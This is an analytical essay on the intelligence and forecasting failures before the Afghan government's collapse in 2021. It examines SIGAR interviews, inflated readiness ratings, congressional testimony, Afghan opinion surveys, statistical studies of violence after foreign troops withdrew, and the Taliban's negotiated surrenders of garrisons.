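The largest collection of interviews is the Afghanistan Papers, which The Washington Post published in December 2019. SIGAR began its Lessons Learned project in 2014 to find out which American policies in Afghanistan had failed, and its staff interviewed more than 600 people over the next four years. Most were Americans who had served under George W. Bush or Obama, and only about 20 were Afghan officials. The Post sued SIGAR twice and obtained records of 428 interviews. About 30 of these are word-for-word transcripts, and the rest are typed notes of widely varying length. The record for John Allen, who commanded the war from 2011 to 2013, is five paragraphs long, while two interviews with Ryan Crocker, a former ambassador to Kabul, fill 95 pages.

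Most interviewees assumed their remarks would stay private, and SIGAR blacked out 366 names before it released the records. The Post wrote that SIGAR had promised anonymity to avoid political controversy. In *Setting the record straight on 'The Afghanistan Papers'*, SIGAR's head, Sopko (2019), replied that the law required him to protect confidential sources, who might otherwise face retaliation. Anonymity probably made the interviewees more candid, but it also prevents readers from checking what those interviewees were in a position to see.

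The notes are not always reliable. Thomas (2020) pointed out in an analysis for Congress, *The Washington Post's "Afghanistan Papers" and U.S. Policy*, that some interviews took place up to 15 years after the events they described. At least four of the named interviewees disputed the views SIGAR had attributed to them.

The project's interviews ended in 2018, so they were not influenced by hindsight about the collapse, but they also don't cover what officials heard in 2021. The main witnesses for that year are the people who spoke to SIGAR for its 2023 report and to the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024. They already knew how the war had ended when they spoke, and the committee was deciding whom to blame.

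### How a rating reached the president

The best-documented example of the pressure is the grading of Afghan units. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) describes how the system worked. Each month, the American and allied mentors advising an Afghan battalion or police district graded it from 1 (the best) to 4. Police mentors filled in a standard checklist, while army mentors relied more on their own judgment. A regional command sent the grades to the joint command in Kabul, where staff checked them and condensed them into a briefing. The Defense Department then sent summaries to the president and Congress.

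SIGAR concluded in 2023 that the ratings were vulnerable to confirmation bias because mentors were judging units they had helped train. It also found that pressure to show gains during the 2009–2012 troop surge often led to selective or overly positive reports.

Of the 31 police districts that held the top grade at some point between February 2009 and January 2010, 22 fell by at least one grade during that year, as did 20 of the 51 top-rated army battalions. The earlier grades may still have been accurate, since units kept losing trained men to desertion and transfers. But the Defense Department had said publicly that a top-rated unit could carry out "independent operations", and these units often could not sustain their performance for a year.

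Afghan commanders, by contrast, had an incentive to avoid top grades, because an army unit that earned one lost some of its mentors' help, and a police unit lost all of it. But the Americans did the grading, and once they moved on to weaker units, they were no longer there to notice if the top-rated ones declined.

The police district of Baghlan-e Jadid in northern Afghanistan received the top grade in August 2008 and kept it until it "graduated" in June 2009, according to the news agency IPS. When SIGAR's inspectors asked to visit, American police mentors refused to take them. elEconomista's *System to assess Afghan forces flawed* reported that the district was "overrun" by February 2010.

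Short tours made it easier to report success. One American official complained that the United States had "14 1-year engagements" in Afghanistan rather than a single 14-year one. Michael Flynn, a general who had run military intelligence in Afghanistan, told SIGAR that brigade and battalion commanders arrived for six or nine months with orders to protect the population and defeat the enemy, and that all of them left saying they had succeeded. Many may have been right about their own tours. But eight National Guard units in succession trained the Afghan army between 2003 and 2009, and new arrivals often preferred their own methods, so the army could lose under one unit what it had gained under the last without anyone reporting a loss.

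Reports also lost detail on their way up. Flynn said that intelligence became "consolidated and really watered down" as commanders and policymakers each added their own slant. He had helped to run the system he was criticising, but other witnesses described something similar. Bob Crowley, an army colonel who advised commanders in Kabul in 2013 and 2014, said that headquarters would listen to bad news about problems that a new rule could fix, such as armoured vehicles running over children. He said it did not welcome doubts about the Afghan government's willingness or capacity, or concerns about its corruption. If Crowley was right, headquarters was screening out the information that forecasters most needed, because the speed of the collapse depended heavily on whether Afghan soldiers were willing to fight.

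### An illustration with five levels

Small changes at each level can add up to a seriously misleading report. In this invented example, 50 out of 100 Afghan units are failing, and the report passes through five levels of command. At each level, officers review the units still rated as failing and upgrade a tenth of them, perhaps because a unit has a promising new commander or is about to receive trucks. The number rated as failing drops from 50 to 45, then to about 41, 36, 33 and 30:

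50 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30

No level has changed more than five grades out of a hundred, and the officers could probably defend each change. But the president sees 70 units rated acceptable, about 20 of which are failing.

If reports passed through five levels, and a president knew that each level reclassified a tenth of the failing units as passing, the president could calculate the true number of failing units. In practice, nobody at the top would know the rate. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 20% at each level, a report of 30 failing units could mean that between 39 and 92 were actually failing.

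With a steady bias of this kind, reports would still show a worsening trend. If the true number of failing units rose from 50 to 60, the reported number would rise from about 30 to 35. This bias can explain why leaders overestimated the ANDSF's strength, but it does not easily explain why they missed a rapid decline, unless officers upgraded more units as the news got worse.

The example only roughly matches the real chain of command. Staff at the higher levels mostly collected and summarised grades. Nobody has measured how many grades they changed, but SIGAR found in 2010 that the summaries for decision-makers contained outdated data and overstated what Afghan units could do.

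The grading system also changed long before the collapse. SIGAR warned in early 2014 that as American troops left, the U.S. military would have to rely on Afghan forces to rate themselves, according to *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014). The Defense Department had no plan for checking the results. The inflated grades American mentors gave their own trainees therefore explain the overconfidence of 2010 better than that of 2021, although they may have left officials with a lasting belief that the army was improving.

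### Lying, selective reporting and sincere optimism

The Post reported that officials had made a deliberate and sustained effort to mislead the public. Whether they lied also matters for judging the forecasts. If lying was the main problem, officials knew the truth, and the government's secret forecasts should have been much better than its public statements. If subordinates reported selectively, accurate forecasts may have existed at lower levels without reaching senior officials. If almost everyone sincerely believed in progress, the secret forecasts would have been as wrong as the public ones.

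Some witnesses described dishonesty. Crowley said that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible". An unnamed senior official on the National Security Council described constant pressure from the White House and the Pentagon to produce figures showing that Obama's troop surge was working. The official said that a rise in attacks was first attributed to the greater number of American targets and, when attacks were still increasing three months later, to the Taliban getting desperate.

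The number of attacks is no use as a measure to anyone who treats a rise as a sign of success and would presumably treat a fall the same way. In 2009 James Dobbins, a former American envoy, gave a Senate panel a test that could show failure, saying that the United States was losing if the number of Afghans killed was rising. The United Nations counted 3,804 civilian deaths in 2018, the most since it began counting a decade earlier, so by Dobbins's test the war was going badly well before the withdrawal.

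The council official's interview gives a different impression depending on how much of it is quoted. The Post quoted the official as saying that it was "impossible to create good metrics" and that the metrics "were always manipulated". SIGAR's 2023 report contains what is evidently the same passage, but there the official goes on to say that officials had nothing to rely on except the number of attacks. Officials may have been dishonest, as the Post's excerpt suggests, and also have had no good way to measure the war, as SIGAR's suggests.

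The evidence for selective reporting is stronger because some of it was written at the time. In June 2006 Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, reported to the Pentagon that Afghan leaders were terrified the Americans would quietly leave and "the whole thing will collapse again into mayhem". Two months later an adviser gave Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a 40-page classified report on popular anger at the Afghan government. That October, Rumsfeld's speechwriters produced a paper with more than 50 encouraging facts, including that over 19,000 women had received training in poultry management. The facts may all have been true, but Rumsfeld had read much worse news that summer. He still called the paper "an excellent piece" and wanted it widely distributed.

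Officials could also keep bad news from the public without saying anything false. The Center for Public Integrity's *NATO has suddenly classified details Afghan military and police capabilities* (2016) reports that the command in Kabul classified its assessments of Afghan fighting ability, parts of which had been public for nine years. It did so about a month before American marines and British troops began to leave Helmand, one of the most violent provinces. Classification stopped outsiders from checking the assessments, though it would not have misled a president, who could still read them.

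Other misleading reports seem to have involved little or no deceit. One interviewee, given no guidance on how to measure whether aid projects worked, reported how much money had been spent. John Garofano, a strategist who advised marines in Helmand in 2011, recalled an expensive machine that printed huge colour-coded charts. These came with a warning that the figures were not scientific, but nobody was willing to ask what the number of new schools showed.

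Senior officials denied that anyone had lied. General Milley had told reporters in 2013 that Afghan forces were "very, very effective in combat". After the Post's articles, he said that he and many others had given honest assessments based on the facts they had. Mark Esper, then the defense secretary, called the idea of a large conspiracy ridiculous because journalists, members of Congress and inspectors had been visiting the war for 18 years. Jonathan Schroden, whose comparison of the two armies appears earlier, also thought the interviews fell far short of proving a campaign of deliberate lies.

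Sopko told the Washington Post that the Afghanistan Papers showed Americans had "constantly been lied to", but a week later he objected that the Papers were not a "secret" history, since SIGAR had published the same criticisms for years. His January 2020 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee partly reconciles the two positions. "We have incentivized lying to Congress," he said, because officials gained by showing success and by classifying or omitting failures.

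Judging by the leaked intelligence estimates of 2021, lies to the public cannot explain the main forecasting error. Biden's public statement that a Taliban takeover was "highly unlikely" was more optimistic than what the agencies were telling him, but most of their secret estimates also greatly overestimated how long the government would last. Selective reporting, sincere optimism, or ordinary uncertainty about when an army will collapse could explain the error.

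### The warnings that got through

Much of the bad news did reach senior officials. In March 2021 Sopko warned that if all American troops left, the Afghan government "probably would face collapse". The CIA had been pessimistic for years about the state's survival. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans, the secretaries of defense and state, General Milley, General McKenzie, General Miller and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence all advised Biden against withdrawing every soldier. Britain's most senior officer warned that the Taliban would see such a withdrawal as a strategic victory.

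These warnings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the filtering theory, in which leaders never learned how weak the Afghan state was. In The Intercept's *The U.S. Set Up the Afghan Army to Fail*, Schroden said people had been telling the American military "for years" that the Afghan army was too complicated for the country to sustain.

Most of the warnings were about whether the state would fall rather than when. Sopko's conditional forecast was correct but gave no date. Advice to keep troops in Afghanistan is not a forecast, since a general could oppose withdrawal because of al-Qaeda and still expect the government to last two years. Some advisers on the Republicans' list led organisations whose own estimates ran to a year or more.

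The commanders' incentives had also changed. An officer who wants to continue a mission has a reason to say both that it is succeeding and that leaving would ruin it. The National Security Council official had made this point about the surge, saying the figures were meant to suggest the country would deteriorate if the troops left. Pressure to report progress could therefore produce optimism about the army with American support and pessimism about it without that support. A president who had heard such warnings before might reasonably discount them.

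The most direct evidence that someone altered a forecast of the collapse comes from an officer in the State Department's security service. The officer told the House committee about a report predicting that provincial capitals were about to fall and that the ANDSF would fail. The officer was told to change the report and refused, but a "watered-down timeline" eventually went out. The pressure affected the timing, the part of the forecast that mattered most for the evacuation. However, the account comes from a single witness, and the Republicans' summary of it gives neither the report's date nor the original timeline. American diplomats in Kabul also sent a formal message of dissent in July, so some staff who disagreed with official policy did find a way around their superiors.

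### Whether a better forecast would have changed anything

Colonel Seth Krummrich, chief of staff of the military's Special Operations Command, thought Biden had already made up his mind about the withdrawal: "The president decided we're gonna leave, and he's not listening to anybody." Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, told the committee that whether the Taliban were keeping to the Doha agreement was "immaterial" to the decision. If both were right, even a perfect forecast would probably not have kept the troops in Afghanistan.

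Leaving despite such a forecast could still have been reasonable. If Biden believed that the government would fall whenever the Americans left, he could expect another year of war only to delay the collapse. His critics could answer that a small force might have held off the Taliban indefinitely with acceptable casualties and spending. This disagreement depends on what would have happened if the troops had stayed, so estimates of how long Kabul would last without them cannot resolve it.

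The right plan for the embassy depended on when Kabul would fall. An administration that expected this to happen in August could have kept the same schedule for withdrawing troops but reduced the embassy's staff and moved Afghan allies out in the spring. Carol Perez, the official responsible for keeping the embassy running after the troops left, told the committee, "We were still in planning when [Kabul] fell."

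### The House committee's competing accounts

The Republican majority's 2024 report blames the disaster mainly on Biden and his advisers' failure to listen. It says they were determined to leave regardless of the consequences, ignored warnings and misled the public. According to the report, General Miller, who knew the Afghan forces well, attended only one meeting of the National Security Council's deputies during the policy review, and John Bass, a former ambassador, heard from the council only once. The report quotes Milley's view that the evacuation order was "too slow and too late" and blames Ambassador Ross Wilson for resisting cuts to the embassy. Wilson told the committee he was still comfortable with having waited until 15 August to request an evacuation.

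The committee's Democrats, led by Gregory Meeks, replied that the Republicans had chosen testimony to suit a partisan story and had played down Donald Trump's role. Trump had made the Doha agreement and left Biden only 2,500 troops, and the Democrats argued that keeping a force in Afghanistan would have meant sending more Americans to fight the Taliban. The Republicans partly support this reply in their own report, where they concede that Trump's negotiator, Zalmay Khalilzad, shut the Afghan government out of the talks and that this probably damaged its legitimacy. But they also write that Trump decided to "maintain" 2,500 troops, although the force had been about 13,000 when he signed the agreement.

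The Republicans make a strong case that Biden overruled his advisers, and the Democrats' reply about troop numbers does little to excuse the late evacuation. The Republicans' claim that officials were "willfully blind" to intelligence assessments is weaker. The leaked assessments mostly predicted that Kabul would last for months, so an official who believed them would also have been unprepared in August.

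The report also makes those assessments harder to score, because McKenzie said the withdrawal was complete by 12 July, two months before Biden's original deadline. If "six months after the withdrawal" is counted from that day, the June estimate put the collapse in January 2022, five months too late instead of nearly seven. The estimate was still badly wrong, but part of the apparent error arose because US forces left faster than planned.

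### Memory, blame and missing witnesses

The Pentagon's spokesman complained in 2019 that the interviewees in the Afghanistan Papers were using hindsight to comment on their earlier statements. The complaint applies more strongly to testimony given after August 2021. By 2024, a general who recalls predicting a collapse may not remember whether he expected it within a month or within three years.

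Witnesses also had reputations to defend. McKenzie called the decision to keep the embassy fully open the "fatal flaw", which put the blame on diplomats. Officials who had trained the ANDSF and those who had carried out the withdrawal could blame each other's work. These accounts may be true, but testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when Crowley described manipulation at a headquarters where he had worked.

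The choice of witnesses also affects the testimony. SIGAR's interviewers were looking for failures, so they heard about many. Thomas found that some interviewees had praised improvements in health, education and other areas, and that the Post's articles generally left this out. Few interviewees were Afghan, although Afghans knew most about whether their own units would fight. The Afghanistan War Commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) says that the commission has hired an outside organisation to interview civilians inside Afghanistan, including former soldiers, and has collected 43 interviews so far.

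The Afghanistan War Commission's *Second Interim Report* (2025) describes the collapse as "both anticipated and miscalculated", though it presents this as a theme to investigate, not a finding. The commission can test it only against documents written before the collapse. The most useful may be the written advice from Miller and McKenzie that the commission still lacks, because it would show whether either general's warning included a date.

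## Opinion surveys and statistical studies of violence

Between 2006 and 2021, pollsters conducted roughly half a million interviews with Afghans about their government, their security and the Taliban. Unlike much of the later testimony, the answers were free of hindsight. From 2008 to 2014 alone, foreign and Afghan forces logged more than 200,000 insurgent attacks. Yet very little of this work pointed to a collapse in the summer of 2021.

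### The last national survey

The Asia Foundation, an American non-profit, ran a national survey almost every year from 2006. *Afghanistan in 2021* (Akseer, MA and colleagues, 2021) describes the final round, in which 1,347 interviewers questioned 18,362 adults face to face. The interviews ran from 10 July to 2 August 2021, ending 13 days before Kabul fell. The table compares the answers with those from 2019. The 2019 figure on sympathy comes from The Asia Foundation's *Former U.S. Ambassador to Afghanistan Spotlights 2019 Afghan Survey*.

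| Answer | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The country is going in the right direction | 36.1% | 21.1% |
| No sympathy at all for the Taliban | 85% | 88% |
| The army is getting better at providing security | 57.5% | 42.4% |
| The police are getting better at providing security | 44.4% | 32.9% |
| Fears for the family's safety at least sometimes | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Would approve of a relative joining the police | 73.4% | 66.5% |

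Afghans had noticed that the war was going badly, but 64% still said the central government was doing a good job, and about 90% agreed that the army was honest and fair. About 46% expected the foreign withdrawal to have mostly negative effects. Only 8% of these, or about 4% of everyone interviewed, gave a Taliban takeover as their main reason. Many more said that security would worsen or fighting would increase, and some of them may have expected a takeover too.

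Opinions of the army were also a poor guide to where resistance would last. In the eastern province of Nangarhar, 80% of respondents said the army was getting better at providing security, while in Panjshir, north of Kabul, fewer than 8% did. Nangarhar fell by mid-August, and Panjshir held out longer than any other province. Panjshir had long been peaceful, so its people had little improvement to notice, and all of those interviewed called the army honest and fair. Two provinces cannot establish a pattern, but ranking provinces by their answers to this question would have put Panjshir near the bottom.

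Forecasters could not have used these results, because the foundation published them after the government had fallen. The pandemic had reduced the 2020 round to short telephone surveys, so the latest full survey was from 2019, and its results were mildly encouraging. According to ACSOR's *Asia Foundation Releases 2019 Survey of the Afghan People* (2019), the share of Afghans who thought the country was going in the right direction had risen from 33% to 36%, the highest since 2015. Satisfaction with the central government had also been rising since 2016. Another research group surveyed Afghans' social and political values in April 2021, but The Diplomat's *What Are the Social and Political Values of the Afghan People?* (2022) described those results as "recently released" ten months after the collapse.

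### Half the population out of reach

In July 2021, 49% of Afghans lived in districts that the Asia Foundation's teams could not enter, and another 4% lived where only male interviewers could go. The other 47% lived where both men and women could interview, down from 66% in 2019. When fighting or the Taliban closed off a village, supervisors chose another, in the same district if they could. They replaced 39% of the villages and neighbourhoods in the original sample, up from 7% in 2008. The teams held no interviews in Ghazni province or in the rural parts of Kunduz and Faryab.

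The survey's margin of error, 1.1 percentage points, covers only the chance involved in picking some people and not others. It does not allow for people whom no interviewer could have picked. Suppose that half of all adults were out of reach and that 88% of the rest had no sympathy for the Taliban. The national figure then depends on what the missing half thought:

Lowest possible: 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 0% = 44%

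Highest possible: 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 100% = 94%

Neither extreme is believable, since people do not become Taliban supporters just because the Taliban control their district. But the interviews alone cannot narrow the range.

The places interviewers could not reach were also evidence. The share of the population they could reach fell by 19 points in two years, a larger change than in any answer in the table. The replacement rate was less informative because it had already reached 39% in 2017. In 2021 statisticians produced 14 versions of the sampling plan as districts became unreachable, which probably kept the rate from rising further. Both figures also had the same weakness as the district maps, because they mostly tracked the countryside.

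NATO paid for its own survey, the Afghanistan Nationwide Quarterly Assessment Research (ANQAR). *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) uses its records for 2008 to 2016, which cover about 370,000 respondents. Local contractors asked village elders for permission to enter. Where they could not enter, they interviewed residents travelling in neighbouring areas. This method captured some opinions from closed villages, but residents who could travel may have differed from those who stayed at home.

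Over nearly nine years of surveys, an average of 51% of respondents in each district said Afghan forces brought security to their area, 38% thought the army would most likely defeat the insurgents, and 19% said the Taliban controlled the area. The records end five years before the collapse, so these averages don't measure opinion in 2021.

### Asking about the Taliban indirectly

People within reach of an interviewer may still hide their views. A villager who admits to liking the Taliban may fear arrest, and one who condemns them may fear a visit from the Taliban. In the 2021 survey, 48% of respondents said that a year earlier they had felt unsafe expressing opinions about the government in public. (Hidden opinions can also make political change sudden, which the next section takes up.)

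An endorsement experiment gets round this by never asking what people think of an armed group. Researchers describe a policy to everyone, but tell a randomly chosen part of the sample that the group supports it. Because chance alone decides who hears which version, the two sets of people should otherwise be alike, and any difference in their answers measures the effect of the group's name:

Effect = share who agree when the group backs the policy − share who agree when no backer is named

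A respondent can reject the policy without revealing a view of the group, since there are many other reasons to reject it. Researchers learn only the average views among respondents.

The Asia Foundation's 2021 questionnaire included four such experiments, with the following shares in favour:

| Proposal | No backer named | Taliban proposal | Government proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the election commission | 79.6% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
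| Strengthen the anti-corruption office | 78.9% | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| Reform the prisons | 73.2% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| Elect district councils directly | 78.4% | 69.6% | 79.6% |

Attaching the Taliban's name to a proposal cut support by about 9 points on average, so roughly one in nine of the people who would have agreed with it turned against it. The samples were large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The drop is much smaller than one might expect when 88% said they had no sympathy for the Taliban. This difference does not prove that people lied when asked directly, because somebody who hates the Taliban may still want better prisons. Some respondents may also have doubted that the Taliban would ever propose elections.

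The government's name raised support by only 1.5 points on average. Support was already high, which left limited room for a rise, but the result hardly suggests deep loyalty. An analyst who saw only the direct answers, in which 64% approved of the government's work and 88% rejected the Taliban, would probably have overestimated how much the public's preference for the government would help it.

The best-known endorsement experiment of the war dates from about a decade earlier. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) examined how people's loyalties change when one side harms them, using 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces, the heart of the insurgency. Harm by the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, reduced support for ISAF and increased support for the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support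 for ISAF.

Given this asymmetry, fear of the Taliban was not a safe basis for expecting resistance in 2021. In that year's survey, 71% of respondents said they would feel a lot of fear on meeting the Taliban, but Taliban violence had not driven people towards the other side in 2011. The comparison is loose, since the 2011 experiment concerned foreign soldiers and covered only five provinces.

### Violence before and after foreign troops left

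Between 2011 and 2014, ISAF had already transferred responsibility for security to Afghan forces in five successive groups of districts and closed most of its bases. Fetzer and colleagues used this staggered timetable to estimate how each step affected violence. They combined the declassified military log of attacks with the NATO survey to check whether residents had noticed the same changes that soldiers recorded.

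For the handover, they used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in districts that Afghan forces had taken over with the change, over the same period, in districts where ISAF was still in charge. If attacks fell from 20 to 15 in the first kind of district and from 20 to 18 in the second, the estimated effect of the handover would be:

(15 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −3

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, provided that both kinds of district were following similar trends beforehand. This was open to doubt, because President Hamid Karzai made the final choice of districts, partly to achieve an ethnic balance. But Fetzer and colleagues found no sign that violence was falling in the chosen districts before their handover.

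The physical departure of foreign troops was harder to study. A simple comparison found almost no effect, but officers may have closed bases first where they expected calm, which would hide any harm from leaving. Heavy equipment had to leave through ten large airfields, so bases far from those airfields tended to close first. The researchers therefore used a district's travel distance to the nearest of these airfields to predict when troops left, assuming that this distance did not otherwise affect how violence changed after 2011. They adjusted for the distance to ordinary airports and provincial borders, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

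The table gives the estimates from models that include both steps. The percentages are approximate conversions from a logarithmic scale.

| Measure | Effect of the handover | Effect of foreign troops leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks causing casualties | −19% | +95% |
| Direct-fire attacks | −14% | +77% |
| Explosions of improvised bombs | −19% | +117% |
| Residents who said security had improved | +6.2 points | −17.7 points |
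| Residents who said the Taliban had grown weaker | +6.1 points | −20.5 points |
| Residents who said Afghan forces brought security | +4.4 points | −12.1 points |
| Residents who saw the Afghan army at least monthly | −0.8 points | +16.0 points |

A simpler model of the handover alone estimates that attacks causing casualties fell by 9% to 13%. The rise after the troops left is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the same measure runs from an increase of 6% to one of 256%, and the interval for direct-fire attacks includes zero. The direction is more convincing than the size because the military's records and the residents' answers agree on it.

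The last two rows suggest that an army's presence is a poor measure of how well it provides security. After foreign troops left, residents saw Afghan soldiers more often but were less likely to say that Afghan forces brought security.

### How a patient enemy makes calm misleading

Fetzer and colleagues argue that the Taliban were "lying low", holding back until the foreigners had gone. They model this as a simple game with two periods. In the first, NATO stands aside and watches how much the local Taliban attack, then decides whether to stay for the second. NATO does not know whether the Taliban are strong enough to beat the Afghan forces, and the Taliban care more about the second period than the first.

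Suppose NATO sees a 40% chance that the Taliban are strong. Let the cost to NATO of a Taliban offensive in the second period be 1, and the cost of staying to prevent it be 0.6. If the Taliban attack early, they reveal their strength, and NATO stays because 0.6 is less than 1. If they keep quiet, NATO leaves, because the expected cost of leaving is only 0.4. Strong Taliban therefore do better by waiting. The same thing happens whenever:

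chance that the Taliban are strong < cost of staying < 1

In this situation the calm carries no information, because strong and weak Taliban both keep quiet. NATO should still see a 40% chance that they are strong. An observer who wrongly believes that strong Taliban would hold back only one time in five will draw a very different conclusion:

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 12%

The observer becomes much more confident in the Afghan army for no good reason. The Pentagon may have made this mistake in July 2013, when it reported that Afghan forces had performed effectively, "losing no major bases or district centers to the insurgency".

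The evidence for deliberate waiting is indirect, since it comes from the pattern of attacks and not from Taliban orders. The researchers tested other explanations. A drop in the number of foreign targets might have reduced attacks at first, but it cannot explain the later rise. Afghan forces might have fought better while foreigners were still supporting them, but they found no sign that the handover brought extra air support, medical evacuations or bomb clearance. The researchers could not rule out that the Taliban held back simply to let NATO pack up faster, whatever NATO believed about their strength.

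The theory fits 2020 and 2021 only in part. After the Doha agreement the Taliban spared the departing Americans but stepped up their attacks on Afghans, so the national totals did not suggest calm. Local calm could still mislead, since a district may have few attacks because the government is secure, the Taliban already run it, elders have arranged a truce, or the Taliban are waiting for a better moment. Forecasts of deaths from early-warning models are ambiguous in the same way.

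### Civilians' attitudes and commanders' decisions

Most of these studies measured what civilians thought or said they would do. *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (Lyall, Shiraito and Imai) surveyed 2,700 people in 100 villages about a campaign to recruit informants against the insurgents. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) tested whether job training and cash payments changed the loyalties of 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar. Civilian loyalties matter in a long counterinsurgency because an army depends on local people for information. In August 2021, however, the speed of the collapse depended mainly on whether garrison commanders and local leaders fought, fled or surrendered. Surveys of randomly chosen homes would have reached few soldiers on duty and hardly any commanders.

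People could also dislike the Taliban without being willing to keep fighting them. The 2021 survey described possible peace deals with randomly varied terms. 61% of respondents would have supported a deal that gave the Taliban majority influence over the government, compared with 65% for a deal that did not. A commander with no sympathy for the Taliban could likewise surrender if he expected no ammunition or reinforcements.

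The question about a relative joining the police came closer to measuring willingness to fight. Among respondents who would not approve or were unsure, 34% mentioned the high death toll, 23% the lack of good leaders or government, and 12% fear of the Taliban or al-Qaeda. These answers suggest that doubts about leadership deterred more people than fear of the enemy did. But approval had fallen by only 7 points in two years, which gave little sign that the army was about to dissolve.

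Surveying commanders would have been difficult because they had even more reason than villagers to hide their views, and because an endorsement experiment needs large groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point effect with a single question, researchers need about 400 people in each of two groups, and Afghanistan had only about 400 districts. Using several questions would reduce the number of people needed, but the results would still be averages, which could suggest that commanders as a whole were wavering but not identify which garrisons would surrender first.

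### Past effects and sudden breaks

Difference-in-differences is useful because it subtracts changes that affect all the districts being compared, but this also makes it poorly suited to predicting a national collapse. If confidence in the army had dropped by 30 points everywhere in a single month, the estimated effect would have been zero. Much of the collapse in August 2021 was probably a change of this kind, as soldiers across the country lost faith in the government at about the same time.

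Fetzer and colleagues also adjusted for violence spreading between districts, to keep it from distorting their estimates, and most of their results held up. Someone forecasting a collapse would have needed to study that spread directly and ask how much one garrison's surrender raised the chance of the next.

An estimate of how withdrawal affects violence also does not show when a government will fall. The Afghan government survived for more than six years after the handover ended in 2014, with some foreign troops still in the country. Fetzer and colleagues describe a similar lull and surge around the Soviet withdrawal of 1989, after which the Afghan government lasted about three years. A forecaster who accepted all their findings could still have expected the government to last until 2024 or beyond.

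These researchers did not set out to forecast a collapse. The Asia Foundation tracked public opinion, Lyall, Blair and Imai studied how harm changes loyalties, and Fetzer and colleagues measured the effects of a withdrawal that had already taken place. Judged by those aims, their work did not fail by missing the date of the collapse. A reader would be wrong, however, to treat the government's approval rating, or a fall in attacks, as a measure of how long the state could survive.

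Fetzer and colleagues did draw sound lessons for the future. In a version dated January 2021, they warned that insurgents may wait out an announced withdrawal. They also cited reports of American intelligence that the Taliban were prepared to overwhelm Ghani's government once US forces left. The *American Economic Review* published the study in July, a month before Kabul fell. They gave no date or probability for the danger and, like most of the official estimates, placed it after the Americans' departure.

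## Surrender deals and the theory of sudden collapse

The commanders of a few hundred garrisons largely decided how fast Afghanistan fell in 2021, but pollsters had asked civilians for their views of the Taliban. Many commanders gave up their posts after negotiations. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, an independent research group, tracked these takeovers by telephoning people in the districts. Its report *Menace, Negotiation, Attack* (Clark 2021) counted 197 district centres that the Taliban captured and held between 1 May and 14 July, and ten that the government won back. The Taliban fought for some of them, but "a mix of menace and negotiation" was often enough.

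The Taliban's spokesman went further, saying that most of the north-eastern districts the group took at the start of July fell without a fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taliban takes districts in northern Afghanistan as troops flee* (2021). He had an obvious reason to exaggerate. For the network's later history of the offensive, van Bijlert's *Afghanistan’s Conflict in 2021 (1)* compiled 42 interviews from 26 provinces, which describe a mixture of battles, sieges and deals. In Lash-e Juwayn, in the far west, several soldiers died in two nights of fighting before the district fell. In Baraki Barak, south of Kabul, government forces held out against repeated attacks and then left quietly under an agreement.

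### How a garrison surrendered

The Taliban usually began by cutting the road to a post. Then a Taliban "Invitation and Guidance Committee" telephoned the commander with an offer, or village elders brought one to the gate. The soldiers could go home alive, sometimes with money, if they left their weapons and vehicles behind. A district police chief in Wardak province, west of Kabul, received more than ten such calls before he surrendered in May, according to SIGAR.

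That same month in Laghman, east of Kabul, elders negotiated for ten days with the commanders of seven outposts, with a different elder speaking to each commander. At least 120 soldiers and police accepted safe passage to the provincial capital after one of the elders told them that "reinforcements aren't coming".

The soldiers had good reason to believe this. Many had gone months without pay. In Jaghatu, in Ghazni province, the Taliban surrounded the garrison for a week, until the men had no food left and were drinking rainwater. When the Taliban attacked, the garrison held out for an hour and a half.

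A soldier also had to believe that the Taliban would keep their word. They often did, and they filmed the handovers and posted the videos, so the next garrison could see the terms. But TRT World's *The Taliban is convincing Afghan forces not to fight them* quotes an Afghan analyst who said the Taliban "massacred" soldiers in Dawlat Abad, in the north, after the soldiers had surrendered.

Many of the elders wanted to spare their villages a battle, and some were passing on a threat they could hardly refuse to deliver. The government also used elders to reach the Taliban. Sabawoon (2021) recalls in *Taleban Victory or Government Failure?* that in 2019 officials asked elders in Laghman to negotiate the reopening of closed schools. Laghman had three governors in under a year, and some of Sabawoon's sources alleged that a member of parliament had encouraged the surrenders there to discredit the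 provincial governor, though Sabawoon could not confirm this.

The government responded with arrests. By 24 May it had detained 117 security officials in Laghman for negligence or links with the Taliban, and in June it began arresting elders. It later released the officials because it was short of men to defend the province. Detaining the elders probably did more harm than good because it offended people whose help the government needed.

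In mid-June, the Long War Journal's *Taliban takes control of 30 districts in past six weeks* (2021) reported that elders were persuading garrisons to surrender and that the Interior Ministry was arresting the elders for it. Forecasters could have known from public sources, two months before Kabul fell, that the ANDSF was losing ground through negotiation as well as combat.

### Six days in Paktia

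Paktia, a mountainous province on the border with Pakistan, had seen eight fairly calm years before the offensive, and the Taliban did not fully control any of its 14 districts. Most of the districts fell to them within six days in late June. Ruttig and Sadat (2021), in *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat*, reconstructed the order of events from local officials, elders, activists and Afghan news reports.

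| Date | District | How it fell |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Mirzaka | Garrison withdrew after a ten-day siege and heavy fighting |
| 20 June | Ahmadkhel | Taliban captured the army base, reportedly killing three soldiers |
| 21 June | Dzadzi Aryub | Garrison withdrew after a 23-day siege; elders agreed that it would leave its weapons |
| By 22 June | Dand-e Patan, Lezha Mangal | Reinforcements never arrived |
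| 23 June | Tsamkanai | Taliban took the army and police bases without a fight |
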